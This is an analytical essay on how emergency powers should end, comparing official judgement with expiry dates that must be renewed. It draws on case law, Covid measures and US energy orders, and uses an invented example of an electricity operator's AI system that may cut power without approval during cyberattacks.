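# Defining the end of a crisis that has no natural endpoint

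## Why some emergencies have no obvious end

An emergency power is a legal authority that officials may use only while an emergency legally exists, usually because a government has declared one. It lets them act faster than ordinary law allows, or do things that ordinary law forbids. For example, police may search a house without a warrant, ministers may make rules by decree, and soldiers may enforce a curfew. *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a primer from the intergovernmental democracy organisation International IDEA, adds that some constitutions let a government delay elections. Nearly every country has such powers. The International Law Association reports that 166 of the 180 constitutions in one database contained an emergency clause in 2021, and that 123 allowed constitutional rights to be suspended. Some countries rely mainly on statutes instead, as the United States does with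 its National Emergencies Act of 1976.

Human-rights law on emergencies is based on the assumption that they will end. During an emergency, a state may formally suspend some of its duties under a human-rights treaty (known as derogation). The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) requires such measures to be "exceptional and temporary" and the state's main aim to be a return to normality.

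One reason to limit how long an emergency lasts is that emergency measures shift decisions from parliaments and courts to the executive. As the International Law Association points out, they also burden large numbers of people even when every measure is lawful. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, argues that "there is no such thing as a permanent emergency", because an emergency by definition calls for immediate action and that need fades with time. According to *Coronavirus disease COVID-19 pandemic and the Declaration of Public Health Emergency*, an article on Brazil's experience, a government should revoke a declaration whose criteria no longer hold, so that declarations keep their force for the next crisis.

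Law therefore needs an end condition, a rule that fixes when an emergency, or a power granted for it, is over. In *The Final Act*, Paddeu and Waibel (2020) asked how a court or tribunal could determine the end of the Covid pandemic, and observed that scholars had done considerable work on how pandemics and emergencies begin but hardly any on when they end. This matters because a government that breaks a treaty in a crisis may be excused only while the crisis lasts. Among the precedents they cite is a 2005 arbitration award over Argentina's financial collapse, in which the tribunal wrote that "the crisis had been evolving toward normalcy over a period of time". That is probably an accurate account of how most crises end, but it doesn't supply an end date.

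Charters and Heitman (2021) found in *How epidemics end* that historians of disease have also studied origins and climaxes far more than endings. Johnson argues in *Permanent Emergency*, a short law-journal post, that constitutions set out who may declare an emergency and how, but assume a return to normal without providing a procedure for it. Johnson draws mainly on France and Israel, and the claim is too broad, since many constitutions do contain fixed time limits. But emergencies often outlast those limits. The International Law Association lists long states of emergency in Colombia (almost permanent from 1945 to 1995), Syria (1963 to 2011) and Israel (since 1948).

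Some long emergencies are easy to explain. In Paraguay, another of the International Law Association's examples, the dictator Alfredo Stroessner kept emergency rule in place for 35 years, until 1989. Emergencies are harder to explain when officials act in good faith and would be glad to end them, but cannot tell what the end would look like.

### Three courses a crisis can take

Whether a crisis has a recognisable end depends a good deal on its baseline, the level of harm that people treat as normal and measure the crisis against.

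A flood has a clear end because the river falls back to its earlier level. Repairs may take years, but nobody argues about whether the water has gone. Much emergency law seems to be written for emergencies like this. *Emergency Powers in the Interpretation of the Venice Commission*, an article on the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, describes an emergency as "a parenthesis destined to close" with a return to the earlier order, "or, in any case, to something similar". Whether an emergency has ended therefore depends heavily on what counts as "something similar".

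A virus may settle at a new baseline. A disease is endemic when it circulates continually in a population at a more or less expected level. Mendoza, Hartigan-Go and colleagues (2022), in *Public policy (not the coronavirus) should shape what endemic means*, quote the epidemiologist's definition, in which overall rates neither rise nor fall. Such a disease can still kill a great many people every year.

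A textbook example that Paddeu and Waibel reproduce shows that whether a number of cases amounts to a crisis depends on what is normal for the place and time of year. In a place with 100,000 inhabitants, about 900 people catch a stomach illness in a typical July and about 130 in a typical December. If 1,400 people fall ill in July, that is an epidemic, but if 150 fall ill in December, the disease is merely endemic. Where a disease has been absent for a long time, a single case may count as an epidemic.

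Mendoza and colleagues cite a survey from January 2021, less than a year into the Covid pandemic, in which 90 percent of more than 100 immunologists, virologists and infectious-disease researchers expected the virus to become endemic. The World Health Organization lifted its global alert on 5 May 2023. IISD's *WHO declares end to COVID-19 as global health emergency* reports that Covid had become "an established and ongoing health issue". DW's *WHO says COVID-19 is no longer a global health emergency* (2023) records that the organisation's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, stressed on the same day that the disease remained a global health threat. The alert therefore ended without a return to the conditions of 2019. Biology alone could not determine whether the remaining level of illness was one to live with, so somebody had to decide. Charters and Heitman describe the end of an epidemic as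 a matter of social and political negotiation as much as of medicine, and add that it comes at different times for different groups within one society.

Cyber conflict may never settle at a steady level, because the attackers choose the pace. They can stop for a month, change their tools and come back, so a quiet month may mean that the defences work or that the attackers are preparing. Risk from advanced AI is unstable because the technology itself keeps changing, and a level of harm that looked normal for last year's systems may be a poor guide to this year's. In both cases, officials cannot simply wait for harm to level off and treat that level as normal.

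The Mackinac Center's argument is harder to apply to cyberattacks. The need for immediate action fades after a flood and, more slowly, as a virus becomes familiar, but each new cyberattack can be as sudden as the last. A permanent problem can therefore keep producing moments that call for immediate action, and a government facing such a problem will always have a recent example to point to. Terrorism has already had this effect. The International Law Association cites the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, who treats the years after the 2001 attacks as a distinct period in the history of emergencies, one of "permanent emergencies".

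### The threat, the need and the authority

An announcement that an emergency is over may mean that the threat has ended, that a special measure against it is no longer needed, or that the legal authority for that measure has ended, and these can happen years apart.

Ireland's wartime emergency outlasted the war by three decades. On 2 September 1939 both houses of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, resolved that the war in Europe had created a national emergency, which protected wartime security laws from being struck down as unconstitutional. The fighting stopped in 1945 and the Emergency Powers Acts remained in force until September 1946, but under the constitution the declared emergency continued until both houses voted to end it. The Department of the Taoiseach's *National Emergency occasioned by War of 1939-1945* (1954), a memorandum from the Irish prime minister's office, explains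 the delay by saying that it had seemed unwise to take the "irrevocable step" of declaring the emergency over while the world was still unsettled. By 1954 only the Department of External Affairs still objected to ending it. According to an answer given in the Oireachtas (1990), the emergency lasted until 1 September 1976, and the resolutions that ended it declared a new one over the conflict in Northern Ireland.

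A need can end while the threat and the legal authority continue, as happened with one provision of the United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act 2020. It let health bodies in England discharge patients from hospital without first carrying out the usual assessment for continuing care. The pause in assessments lasted from 19 March to 31 August 2020, but the virus went on circulating and the power stayed in law until March 2022. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Two Monthly Report on the status on the non-devolved provisions* (2022) defends keeping the power because hospitals might have needed it again in winter, as a last resort. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on a very broad idea of need. If holding a power in reserve counts as needing it, the need can last as long as the threat does. The department also called the Act's power to close ports a vital contingency, although ministers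 never used it.

The same Act also includes a case in which authority ended before the need for it did. Parliament had limited the Act's temporary provisions to two years, and 17 of them expired at midnight on 24 March 2022. The Department of Health and Social Care acknowledged at the time that the pandemic was "not yet over", and infections were at a record high. About one person in 13 in England had Covid in the week ending 26 March, according to the official estimate in Medical Xpress' *UK's COVID infections hit record high as free tests end* (2022). The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2022) reports a separate study that found 6.37% of people infected between 8 and 31 March, more than twice February's figure. Infections overstate the threat, since vaccines by then gave good protection against severe illness. But at least one of the expired provisions was still needed. It had let retired health staff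 return to work without losing pension benefits, and those staff were still giving vaccinations that March. The department proposed keeping the arrangement until the end of October under ordinary pension regulations.

### An electricity operator under attack

An invented case shows how these distinctions apply when a machine holds the emergency power. Suppose an electricity operator uses software that can recommend disconnecting part of the network. The law requires an engineer to approve every disconnection, because each one leaves homes, and perhaps a clinic, without power. Then a wave of cyberattacks begins, sending false commands to the operator's equipment. The damage spreads in seconds, but an engineer needs several minutes to check what is happening. The government declares an emergency, which allows the operator to let an AI system disconnect parts of the network without human approval.

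Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make decisions that a person would otherwise have to make or approve. Reversion means returning those decisions to people when the end condition is met. For the power network operator, the AI system would go back to recommending disconnections, and the software could not carry one out until an engineer approved it. The system could still monitor the network and raise the alarm, as long as a person decided whether to cut someone's power.

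The attacks come and go, and the operator may never be able to say that the threat has ended. The need for the AI system to disconnect streets could still end, for instance if the operator installs equipment that rejects false commands and so gives its engineers time to think. The system's legal permission to disconnect streets could end on a set date, regardless of what the attackers are doing. If nobody changed the software when the permission ended, the system would go on disconnecting streets as before.

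Governments have four main ways to end an emergency like this one. They can let a minister or regulator weigh the evidence and decide when the operator's permission should stop. They can set a date on which the permission lapses unless someone renews it. They can tie the ending to a measurement, such as the number of successful intrusions staying below a set level for a set time. Or they can stop treating the attacks as an emergency and let parliament decide through normal legislation when, if ever, an AI system may cut off the power without anyone's approval.

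## The case for leaving the ending to official judgement

One argument for letting a minister decide when an emergency ends is that anyone who writes a rule for ending a crisis has to write it before knowing what the crisis will be like. Suppose the government in the electricity example had ruled that the AI system's permission would end after thirty days without a successful intrusion. The attackers could stay quiet for thirty-one days and then return. Or intrusions might continue after new equipment had made them harmless, and the permission would last longer than needed. A minister who can look at all the evidence could avoid both mistakes, although leaving the decision to a minister can look like having no end condition at all. The head of the World Health Organization has this kind of discretion over global health alerts.

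### Schmitt's exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt made the most radical version of this argument in *Political Theology* (1922, translated by George Schwab). He defined the "exception" as a danger so extreme that the existing legal order makes no provision for it, and wrote that it "cannot be circumscribed factually and made to conform to a preformed law". In his view, a constitution can specify who may act in such a case but cannot list the cases or the measures, because "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated". The book's opening sentence, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", follows from this.

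Schmitt applied the same reasoning to the return of normality. In his account, legal rules presuppose a normal situation, since a law on contracts or police searches means little in the middle of a civil war. Somebody therefore has to judge whether conditions are normal enough for the rules to apply. A rule cannot settle this, because it too would apply only if conditions were already normal. Schmitt concludes that "he is sovereign who definitely decides whether this normal situation actually exists". On this view, the power to end an emergency is as important as the power to declare one, and the law cannot constrain either power.

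Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933. That February, an emergency decree had suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire, and the decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. If only the ruler can declare that normal conditions have returned, a ruler who benefits from the emergency never has to end it.

Schmitt's argument also proves less than he wanted. Someone must interpret any rule that refers to "normal conditions", but a rule that ends a power after ninety days does not depend on anyone's view of whether conditions are normal. His argument still supports the more modest claim that no wording written in advance will reliably identify the moment when a crisis is over. That claim is much harder to dismiss, and one can accept it without thinking that the ruler stands above the law.

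### Information and speed

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend official judgement on practical grounds. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they call it "natural, inevitable, and desirable" for power to flow to the executive in an emergency. The executive controls the intelligence services and the police, can keep secrets, and can act within hours. A legislature needs time to debate, and a court considers only the case in front of it, often months later, with only the information the parties bring. Posner and Vermeule argue that judges have no reliable way of telling when officials are wrong, so judges who intervene may well make matters worse.

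The need for speed is a better argument for letting the executive decide when an emergency begins, and gives it no special claim to decide when one ends. A day's delay may be disastrous when an attack starts, but once the attacks seem to have stopped, a week of debate about withdrawing an emergency power does fairly little harm, because the power remains available in the meantime.

The argument about information applies better here. Perhaps only the security services know whether a hostile group has disbanded or is regrouping. But if only the executive sees the evidence, it also controls what everyone else hears about it. The executive is also not always the best-informed party. In the electricity example, the operator holds the records of what the AI system disconnected and why, so the minister would have to rely on a company that may have come to like the arrangement.

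### What courts are willing to check

Judges do review emergencies. The European Convention on Human Rights gives them a test by allowing a state to suspend some of its obligations only in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the European Court, defined this phrase in the *Greek case* (1969). Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands had brought the complaint after a group of colonels seized power in Athens in April 1967 and suspended basic rights.

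The Commission set four conditions. The emergency had to be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation, and threaten the continuance of the community's organised life. It also had to be exceptional, meaning that the normal measures the Convention permits for public safety, health and order were "plainly inadequate". The Commission concluded that the Greek government had not shown that such an emergency existed.

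The last of those conditions can also determine when an emergency ends. If an emergency exists only while normal measures are inadequate, it ends once they are adequate again, even if some of the danger remains. In principle, a court could therefore rule, against the government's wishes, that an emergency had ended.

*Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (Binder, Cerna and colleagues, 2025), the International Law Association's final report on the subject, finds that national courts tend to examine particular measures and rarely question whether the emergency exists. It adds that international bodies that monitor human-rights treaties have generally been "rather generous" about how long emergencies last.

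The United Kingdom's derogations over Northern Ireland show how far this generosity can go. Paddeu and Waibel date them from 1969 to 2001, with a gap that began when the government withdrew its derogation in August 1984, two months before the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where the prime minister was staying. In November 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Brogan* that police had held terrorism suspects too long without bringing them before a judge. The government kept the detention power and derogated again the following month.

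The Court accepted this in *Brannigan and McBride* (1993). It repeated the principle from an earlier Northern Ireland case that national authorities are better placed than international judges because of their "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment". The derogation ended in February 2001, when a new law let judges decide whether to extend detention. Its timing seems to have followed changes in detention law more closely than the level of violence.

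Ten months later the United Kingdom derogated again, because of the September 11 attacks. A new Act let the government detain foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could neither try nor deport. The detainees' case reached the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in 2004. Lord Bingham called the existence of an emergency a "pre-eminently political judgment" and gave great weight to the government's view. Only one of the nine judges, Lord Hoffmann, denied that there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation. The majority still ruled against the detentions, which they found disproportionate and discriminatory, since the Act left British suspects at liberty.

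The case then went to Strasbourg as *A. and Others v United Kingdom* (2009). The detainees relied on the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment 29 and argued that a derogation had to be temporary and that this one had no end in sight. The Court replied that its own case law had "never, to date, explicitly incorporated the requirement that the emergency be temporary". It said the situation in Northern Ireland had shown that a public emergency could last for many years, and noted that Parliament reviewed the detention power annually. Like the House of Lords, it accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against the detentions.

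The two bodies disagree less than they appear to. General Comment 29 refers to temporary *measures*, while the Court was discussing whether the *emergency* must be temporary. The Court added that the length of an emergency may affect whether the response is proportionate, and the General Comment likewise limits the duration of measures to what the situation strictly requires. Under either approach, a government may say for decades that an emergency exists, but a given measure should become harder to justify each year.

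That safeguard relies on outsiders knowing what the government is doing. Binder and colleagues quote another passage of General Comment 29, which requires a state to notify the other parties to the treaty immediately when it extends an emergency and again when it ends a derogation. They report that states often file notices weeks or months late and with too little detail. Most domestic suspensions of rights never lead to a notice.

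### Dating the end of Argentina's crisis

Judges sometimes have to say definitely when a crisis ended, because money depends on it. After Argentina's economy collapsed in late 2001, the government abandoned the peso's fixed link to the dollar and froze the prices utilities could charge. Foreign investors sued under investment treaties. Argentina argued that necessity excused its actions, so the amount it owed could depend on how long the necessity had lasted.

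In *LG&E v Argentina* (2006), a gas distribution case, a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, found that Argentina's emergency ran from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. The tribunal refused to use the dates of Argentina's emergency law. The crisis had begun before the law took effect in January 2002, and the law was still in force when the tribunal ruled because the legislature had extended it several times. The tribunal therefore distinguished a "factual emergency" from a "legislative emergency", and remarked that since 1901 Argentina had spent more time under a declared emergency than not.

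The tribunal had plenty of evidence for the starting date. Unemployment had reached almost 25 percent, nearly half the population was living in poverty, the main share index had fallen by 60 percent, and tens of people had died in looting and riots. For the end date, it used the election of President Néstor Kirchner. An election is an odd way to date an economic recovery, but the choice makes more sense given that the tribunal saw the emergency as above all a breakdown of public order. An orderly election is evidence that a state is working again.

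Other tribunals judged the same crisis differently. In *CMS v Argentina* (2005), another gas company had brought a claim under the same treaty between the United States and Argentina. The tribunal found the crisis severe but short of total collapse and rejected the necessity defence altogether, so it did not need to set an end date. It added that even a valid defence would no longer have applied by the time of its ruling.

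In *Urbaser v Argentina* (2016), a dispute over a water concession near Buenos Aires, the ICSID tribunal accepted that necessity justified the emergency measures of January 2002. It held that the necessity had ended "long before" the measures did, but didn't say when. Instead, it stated the principle that the necessity defence ends as soon as the state has another reasonable way to deal with the problem without breaching its obligations.

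Across these cases, the parties, witnesses and arbitrators put forward at least five possible endings for one crisis.

| Proposed end | Who proposed it | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2002 | Investors in *Urbaser*, as their narrowest position | The economy had begun to recover |
| End of 2002 | Witnesses in *CMS* | The crisis was subsiding |
| 26 April 2003 | *LG&E* tribunal | Presidential election |
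| Mid-2003 | Investors in *Urbaser*, elsewhere in their argument | Economic output was almost back to its earlier level |
| Later than 2006 | Argentina in *Urbaser* | Parts of social and economic life were still not normal |

Each date rests on a defensible idea of what the emergency was. A drafter in 2001 who chose poverty as the test would have got a different end date, possibly years later, than one who chose economic output. This is good evidence for the modest version of Schmitt's claim.

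A government that dates its own emergency has a stake in the answer, which is a reason for caution about who gets to choose. *International Investment Law, Time, and Economics* (Alvarez-Jimenez, 2019) treats the dating of a crisis as a way of dividing its costs between the state and foreign investors. The *LG&E* dates had that effect. A later ICSID award in the case records that Argentina owed damages for its breaches except during the seventeen months of necessity, so each extra month of emergency moved losses from the state to the company.

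The *LG&E* tribunal was aware of this. Argentina had argued that the treaty's emergency clause was self-judging, meaning that the state decides whether the clause applies and a tribunal may check only its good faith. The tribunal disagreed, and thought that a proper check of good faith would have differed little from a full review anyway. *International Investment Law and the Host State's Power to Handle Economic Crises*, a commentary on the decision, argues that the tribunal misconstrued the burden of proof for some of the limits on the necessity defence. The burden of proof matters more in long emergencies, because evidence of what else a government could have done gets harder to assemble as the years pass.

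So, contrary to Schmitt, outsiders can decide that an emergency has ended, even against the government's own declaration. But the *LG&E* ruling came more than three years after the date it set for the end of the emergency. It settled who would pay but left Argentina's emergency law in force.

### Who takes the blame

Even an honest and well-informed official faces lopsided incentives. If a minister ends an emergency and an attack follows a week later, there will be identifiable victims, an inquiry, and a signed decision to blame. If the minister ends it a year too late, the harm is spread out and hard to prove. Some people will have been detained longer than necessary or lived under restrictions that no longer did any good, but nobody can show that ending the emergency sooner would not have led to an attack. A cautious official will therefore wait, as Irish governments did after 1945.

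This argument rests on incentives, and the historical record can support it only loosely. Türkiye declared an emergency over terrorist attacks in 1987 and lifted it in the last two provinces in 2002, according to Binder and colleagues. Ireland spent almost 56 years under declared emergencies, until 1995, counting the one that replaced its wartime emergency in 1976. Algeria's emergency lasted 19 years. One would expect emergencies this long if officials feared blame, but also if the threat persisted, governments enjoyed the powers, or exceptions became normal.

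Defenders of official judgement reply that governments also face pressure to end an emergency. Emergencies are expensive, voters tire of them, and a government that keeps one going too long can lose an election. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule argue that politics and public opinion restrain a modern president far more than law does. A president who wants the public to believe a threat is real has reason to accept outside scrutiny, for instance by giving posts to members of the other party or setting up an independent commission.

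The reply is persuasive for measures that burden nearly everyone. Lockdowns closed businesses and kept voters at home, and governments were under heavy pressure to lift them. The United Kingdom let most of its temporary Covid powers lapse in a month of record infections, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials always favour delay.

The reply is much weaker where the burden falls on a few people. The British detention power of 2001 applied only to foreign nationals, most of whom cannot vote in a general election, and it placed almost no burden on ordinary voters. Prolonging an emergency may even save money for those in charge. An electricity operator whose AI system disconnects streets without approval needs fewer engineers on duty at night, so ending the emergency would add to its wage bill. Few customers would press for a change until the system disconnected a building by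 mistake.

Elections also have to be genuine to discipline leaders, and popular pressure can take a very long time to build. Algeria lifted its emergency only in 2011, after a period of protest. Even a legislature's refusal to extend an emergency may change little. Binder and colleagues describe how Nigeria's House of Representatives refused in November 2014 to extend an emergency declared against the armed group Boko Haram, while the Senate remained stalled. The emergency lapsed, but a US State Department report found that this had "little to no effect on day-to-day operations" in the three states affected.

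Posner and Vermeule's defence of the quality of executive decisions also assumes that the executive makes a decision. An emergency that lasts until somebody ends it can continue without one, and better incentives would not solve that problem. Ireland's wartime emergency lasted until 1976, but for most of that time ministers had no need to consider whether the war still posed a threat.

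## The case for expiry dates that someone must renew

An expiry date, or sunset, is a date on which an emergency power lapses unless someone acts to renew it. If the Irish resolutions of 1939 had included one, someone would have had to propose each extension and explain how the war was still relevant to it.

An expiry date works even when people disagree about what the crisis is, as they did about Argentina's. Anyone can check whether ninety days have passed, including a judge who has never seen the secret intelligence.

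An expiry date also requires the government to persuade people who can refuse renewal, rather than leaving critics to prove that the crisis is over, often with evidence that only the government holds. It also shifts blame for ending the emergency away from ministers, since the powers can lapse without a minister's signature. The Mackinac Center adds the constitutional argument that an emergency lends the legislature's power to the executive, and that the two branches are no longer really separate if the executive decides when to give it back.

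A legislature that picks an expiry date in advance will probably misjudge when the crisis will end, as Britain's did with Covid. Defenders of expiry dates accept this, because the date only sets when somebody must decide again.

### Setting the clock

If parliament wants to put a time limit on the electricity operator's permission to let its AI system disconnect streets, it has to choose how long the limit should be. If the operator needs six months to install equipment that rejects false commands, a two-week limit would require about a dozen votes before anything had changed, and members would soon stop reading the papers. Under a two-year limit, the system could go on disconnecting streets for eighteen months after the reason had gone. A sensible limit is roughly the time in which the evidence could change. In practice, legislators seem to settle the number by bargaining. The Mackinac Center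 records that Michigan's emergency management bill of 1976 began with no limit, acquired a 14-day limit before the governor signed it, and got its present 28 days in 2002.

Parliament must also decide who may renew. Both the operator and the energy minister have reasons to renew, the operator because of cost and the minister for fear of blame. A legislature has weaker reasons, though a government with a safe majority can usually count on its members' votes. Israel's Basic Law, for example, limits an emergency to a year but lets a simple majority renew it indefinitely, according to Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004).

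Whether an emergency lapses or continues when parliament does not vote may matter more than the size of the majority required. Germany requires two-thirds of the Bundestag, its lower house, to declare a "state of defence", and the upper house must agree. Once declared, it continues until both houses vote to end it, so a deadlocked parliament would prolong it. In Nigeria in 2014, the emergency needed a fresh vote to continue, and deadlock ended it.

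Finally, the law must settle whether the government may declare the same emergency again. If it can do so the next morning, the expiry date adds paperwork but doesn't limit the government's power. But a complete ban would be reckless, because the attackers might return the day after the power lapsed. Ancient Rome accepted some of that risk by limiting a dictator to six months and barring him from renewing his term or naming a successor. Ackerman reports that about ninety men held the office over three hundred years and none broke the rule, but doubts that a modern democracy could copy it. Rome replaced its ordinary leaders every year anyway, while a modern country would have to remove an experienced prime minister in the middle of a crisis.

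### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman, writing after the attacks of September 2001, expected further occasional terrorist strikes, each followed by public panic. He thought such attacks did not threaten the survival of a stable democracy, and saw the danger as a government that would be "too strong in the long run". His remedy, the "supermajoritarian escalator", makes each renewal harder to win than the one before.

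Section 37 of South Africa's constitution uses a milder form of the same idea. It also requires a public debate before every extension, according to the text reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*.

| Stage | Ackerman's scheme | South Africa, section 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any vote | One week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | 21 days |
| First extension | Majority, for two or three months | Majority of all members, for up to three months |
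| Second extension | 60 percent, for two months | 60 percent, for up to three months |
| Third extension | 70 percent, for two months | 60 percent, for up to three months |
| Every later extension | 80 percent, for two months | 60 percent, for up to three months |

Under Ackerman's timetable, a government would need 80 percent support within eight months and would have to win six votes in the first year. He expects few emergencies to survive that, because modern societies are too divided to sustain such majorities.

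Ackerman also thinks the threshold should rise because a six-month detention does more damage than a week-long one and so should require a stronger justification. The rising threshold gives a president who will soon need the opposition's votes a reason to use the powers with restraint now. It also gives cautious legislators an excuse to oppose a later renewal. They can vote for the emergency in the first week, when it would pass without them, and say a few months later that they have already supported the government twice.

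To judge whether enough legislators would ever vote against renewal, Ackerman looked at the Congress that passed the USA PATRIOT Act by overwhelming margins in 2001. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had scored House members on fifteen civil liberties issues, and 115 of them sided with the ACLU on 80 percent of the issues. In a full House of 435, 88 votes can block a measure that requires 80 percent. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because most scorecard votes take place in calmer conditions than the weeks after a massacre.

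Ackerman saw that the scheme could backfire, because a government that depends on its opponents' votes has more reason to hide mistakes such as locking up innocent people. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document, and require the committees to report before each vote. He also addresses redeclaration in a footnote. After an emergency lapses at the 80 percent stage, a new one needs 80 percent at first, then 70 percent after two months, then 60, then a bare majority. The government can still respond to a second attack, but it can't reset the threshold by waiting a day.

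The scheme is hardest to defend when the threat really does continue, because at the 80 percent stage just over a fifth of the legislature can end a power that everyone else thinks necessary. Ackerman concedes that his design suits "episodic terrorism", and that no legal structure would prevent a disaster for civil liberties if attacks became too frequent. This is a serious limitation for constant cyberattacks. A defender could reply that if the AI system still needs to disconnect streets after eight months, parliament has had plenty of time to write an ordinary law about it.

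South Africa's experience suggests two further cautions. The African National Congress held more than 60 percent of the seats in the National Assembly from before section 37 took effect in 1997 until 2019. Throughout that time it could have renewed an emergency alone, so the second threshold would have restrained it no more than the first. When Covid arrived, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of using section 37. That statute let a minister extend the state of disaster month by month, and it stayed in place from March 2020 to April 2022.

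### Michigan's 28 days

Michigan had two emergency laws, and only one set a time limit. The Michigan Legislature's *Emergency Management Act* (1976) required the governor to declare an emergency over after 28 days unless both houses approved an extension for a specific number of days. The other, from 1945, let an emergency last until the governor declared it over.

On 1 April 2020 Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared a Covid emergency under both the 1945 law and the 1976 Act. The legislature did not approve an extension beyond 30 April, and on that day Whitmer signed three orders. The State of Michigan's *Executive Order 2020-66* (2020) ended the emergency under the 1976 Act, as the Act required. *Executive Order 2020-67* continued the emergency under the 1945 law. *Executive Order 2020-68* declared a new emergency under the 1976 Act, over the same virus. Whitmer later redeclared the emergency,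 and *Executive Order 2020-127* of 18 June replaced an earlier redeclaration.

Medical practices that could not perform non-essential procedures under one of Whitmer's orders sued in federal court, which referred the questions of state law to the Michigan Supreme Court. The court ruled on 2 October in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020). Page-Gourley (2020), in *Michigan Supreme Court*, reports that the judges agreed unanimously that a declaration under the 1976 Act could last only 28 days without the legislature's approval, so Whitmer had had no authority under that Act since 30 April. The judges were divided on the 1945 law. According to Miller Johnson's *Michigan Supreme Court Strikes Down Governor Whitmer's COVID Orders* (2020), an account by a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, the court struck that law down because it gave legislative power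 to the executive.

The judges' unanimity is good evidence that anyone can check whether a time limit has expired. They only had to decide whether a governor could restart a 28-day limit without the legislature, not whether Covid, which had not gone away, was still an emergency. But the ruling took five months, and the orders stayed in force in the meantime. A clause barring the governor from redeclaring the same emergency without a legislative vote would have settled the matter on 1 May.

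### Seven orders for one power plant

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Department of Energy order a power plant to run in wartime, or when "an emergency exists" because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or a similar cause. Congress amended the section in 2015 so that an order which may conflict with environmental rules expires after 90 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The department itself may renew such an order for further 90-day periods for as long as it considers this necessary, without a vote in Congress.

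The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging replacements, and the state regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. That month the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available, and it has kept renewing the order. The seventh order runs from 15 November 2026 to 12 February 2027. The department's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) justifies this renewal by saying that the conditions behind the original order "persist".

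Campbell is one of several such plants. The trade magazine POWER (2026) counted 40 emergency orders and extensions under the section between May 2025 and 17 March 2026, when six plants were running past their planned closure. The renewals have continued. *Energy Department keeps Pennsylvania power units available through winter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an order of 20 November for two more generating units.

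Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organisations challenged the first Campbell order. Inside Climate News reported from the hearing that the administration argued it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed. Three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected this on 11 September 2026. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) held that the department's emergency power covers a risk of substantial harm that "calls for immediate action by DOE in particular", rather than by the states. Earlier administrations had used the power for short crises such as blackouts after extreme weather. The court found that the department was using it to replace the states' long-term planning.

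The order that the judges set aside was set to last 90 days from May 2025, so it had expired more than a year before they ruled. By then the sixth order was in force. Nine weeks after the ruling, the department issued a seventh, saying that it disagreed with the decision and had asked the full court to rehear the case. In mid-November the court had not yet said whether it would, according to *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026).

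Short periods can protect a power from review, because a lawsuit takes longer than 90 days and each renewal gives the challengers a new order to contest. The delay is expensive. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping the Campbell plant open. The daily cost is about $550,000, close to the environmental groups' estimate of more than $600,000.

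Energy Secretary Chris Wright says keeping such plants available has prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. The environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell was ever needed for this. The disagreement is hard to resolve from the record since May 2025, because nobody has seen how the grid would have coped without the plant. Currently, the official who wants the extension also judges whether the case for it is good enough. An independent body that had to approve each renewal could at least have asked for the department's calculations.

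### Review or routine

Critics of expiry dates usually object that renewal becomes a habit. The best-known example is the US National Emergencies Act, which lets a president extend an emergency each year by giving notice, but legislatures also renew out of habit. Johnson describes Israel's renewals as a moment of reassessment that has become routine and predictable. This is partly because other Israeli rules apply only while an emergency exists, and they would stop applying if it lapsed. The longer an emergency lasts, the more rules a government can make that depend on it, and legislators end up voting to avoid legal disruption instead of judging the danger.

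France took a different course. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, it declared an emergency for 12 days, extended it until 2017, and then moved several of the powers into permanent law just before they expired. Johnson chose these two countries to illustrate permanent emergencies, so they show how expiry dates can fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The sunset clauses in the PATRIOT Act had a more mixed record. Congress put an expiry date on 16 of the Act's surveillance provisions, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. That was arguably a rubber stamp, although Congress did add some safeguards along the way. It gave the other two a new expiry date and extended them several times, until in March 2020 the House, the Senate and the president failed to agree and both lapsed for new investigations. This lapse is stronger evidence for expiry dates, because no majority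 ever voted to end those two powers, and without an expiry date they would probably still be in force.

Defenders can use that comparison to answer the charge that renewal becomes routine. A careless renewal is worse than a careful one, but the alternative is often no decision at all, as in Ireland. Even a routine vote records who supported the power and on what grounds, and it gives opponents a known date to prepare for. Defenders can add that the worst cases involve weak renewal rules. Renewal in Israel needs only a simple majority, and the US energy secretary can renew without anyone else's agreement. Whitmer's redeclarations failed in court because Michigan's Act required the legislature's agreement.

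This answer is convincing about who should renew and what should happen if nobody acts. It is less convincing about the quality of the decision, because a hard-won vote can still be poorly informed. When the government asks legislators for another ninety days, they need something to compare the present situation with, or they will fall back on party loyalty and the latest attack. Michigan's Act offered a partial remedy by requiring every declaration to set out, on the first day, "the conditions permitting the termination" of the disaster.

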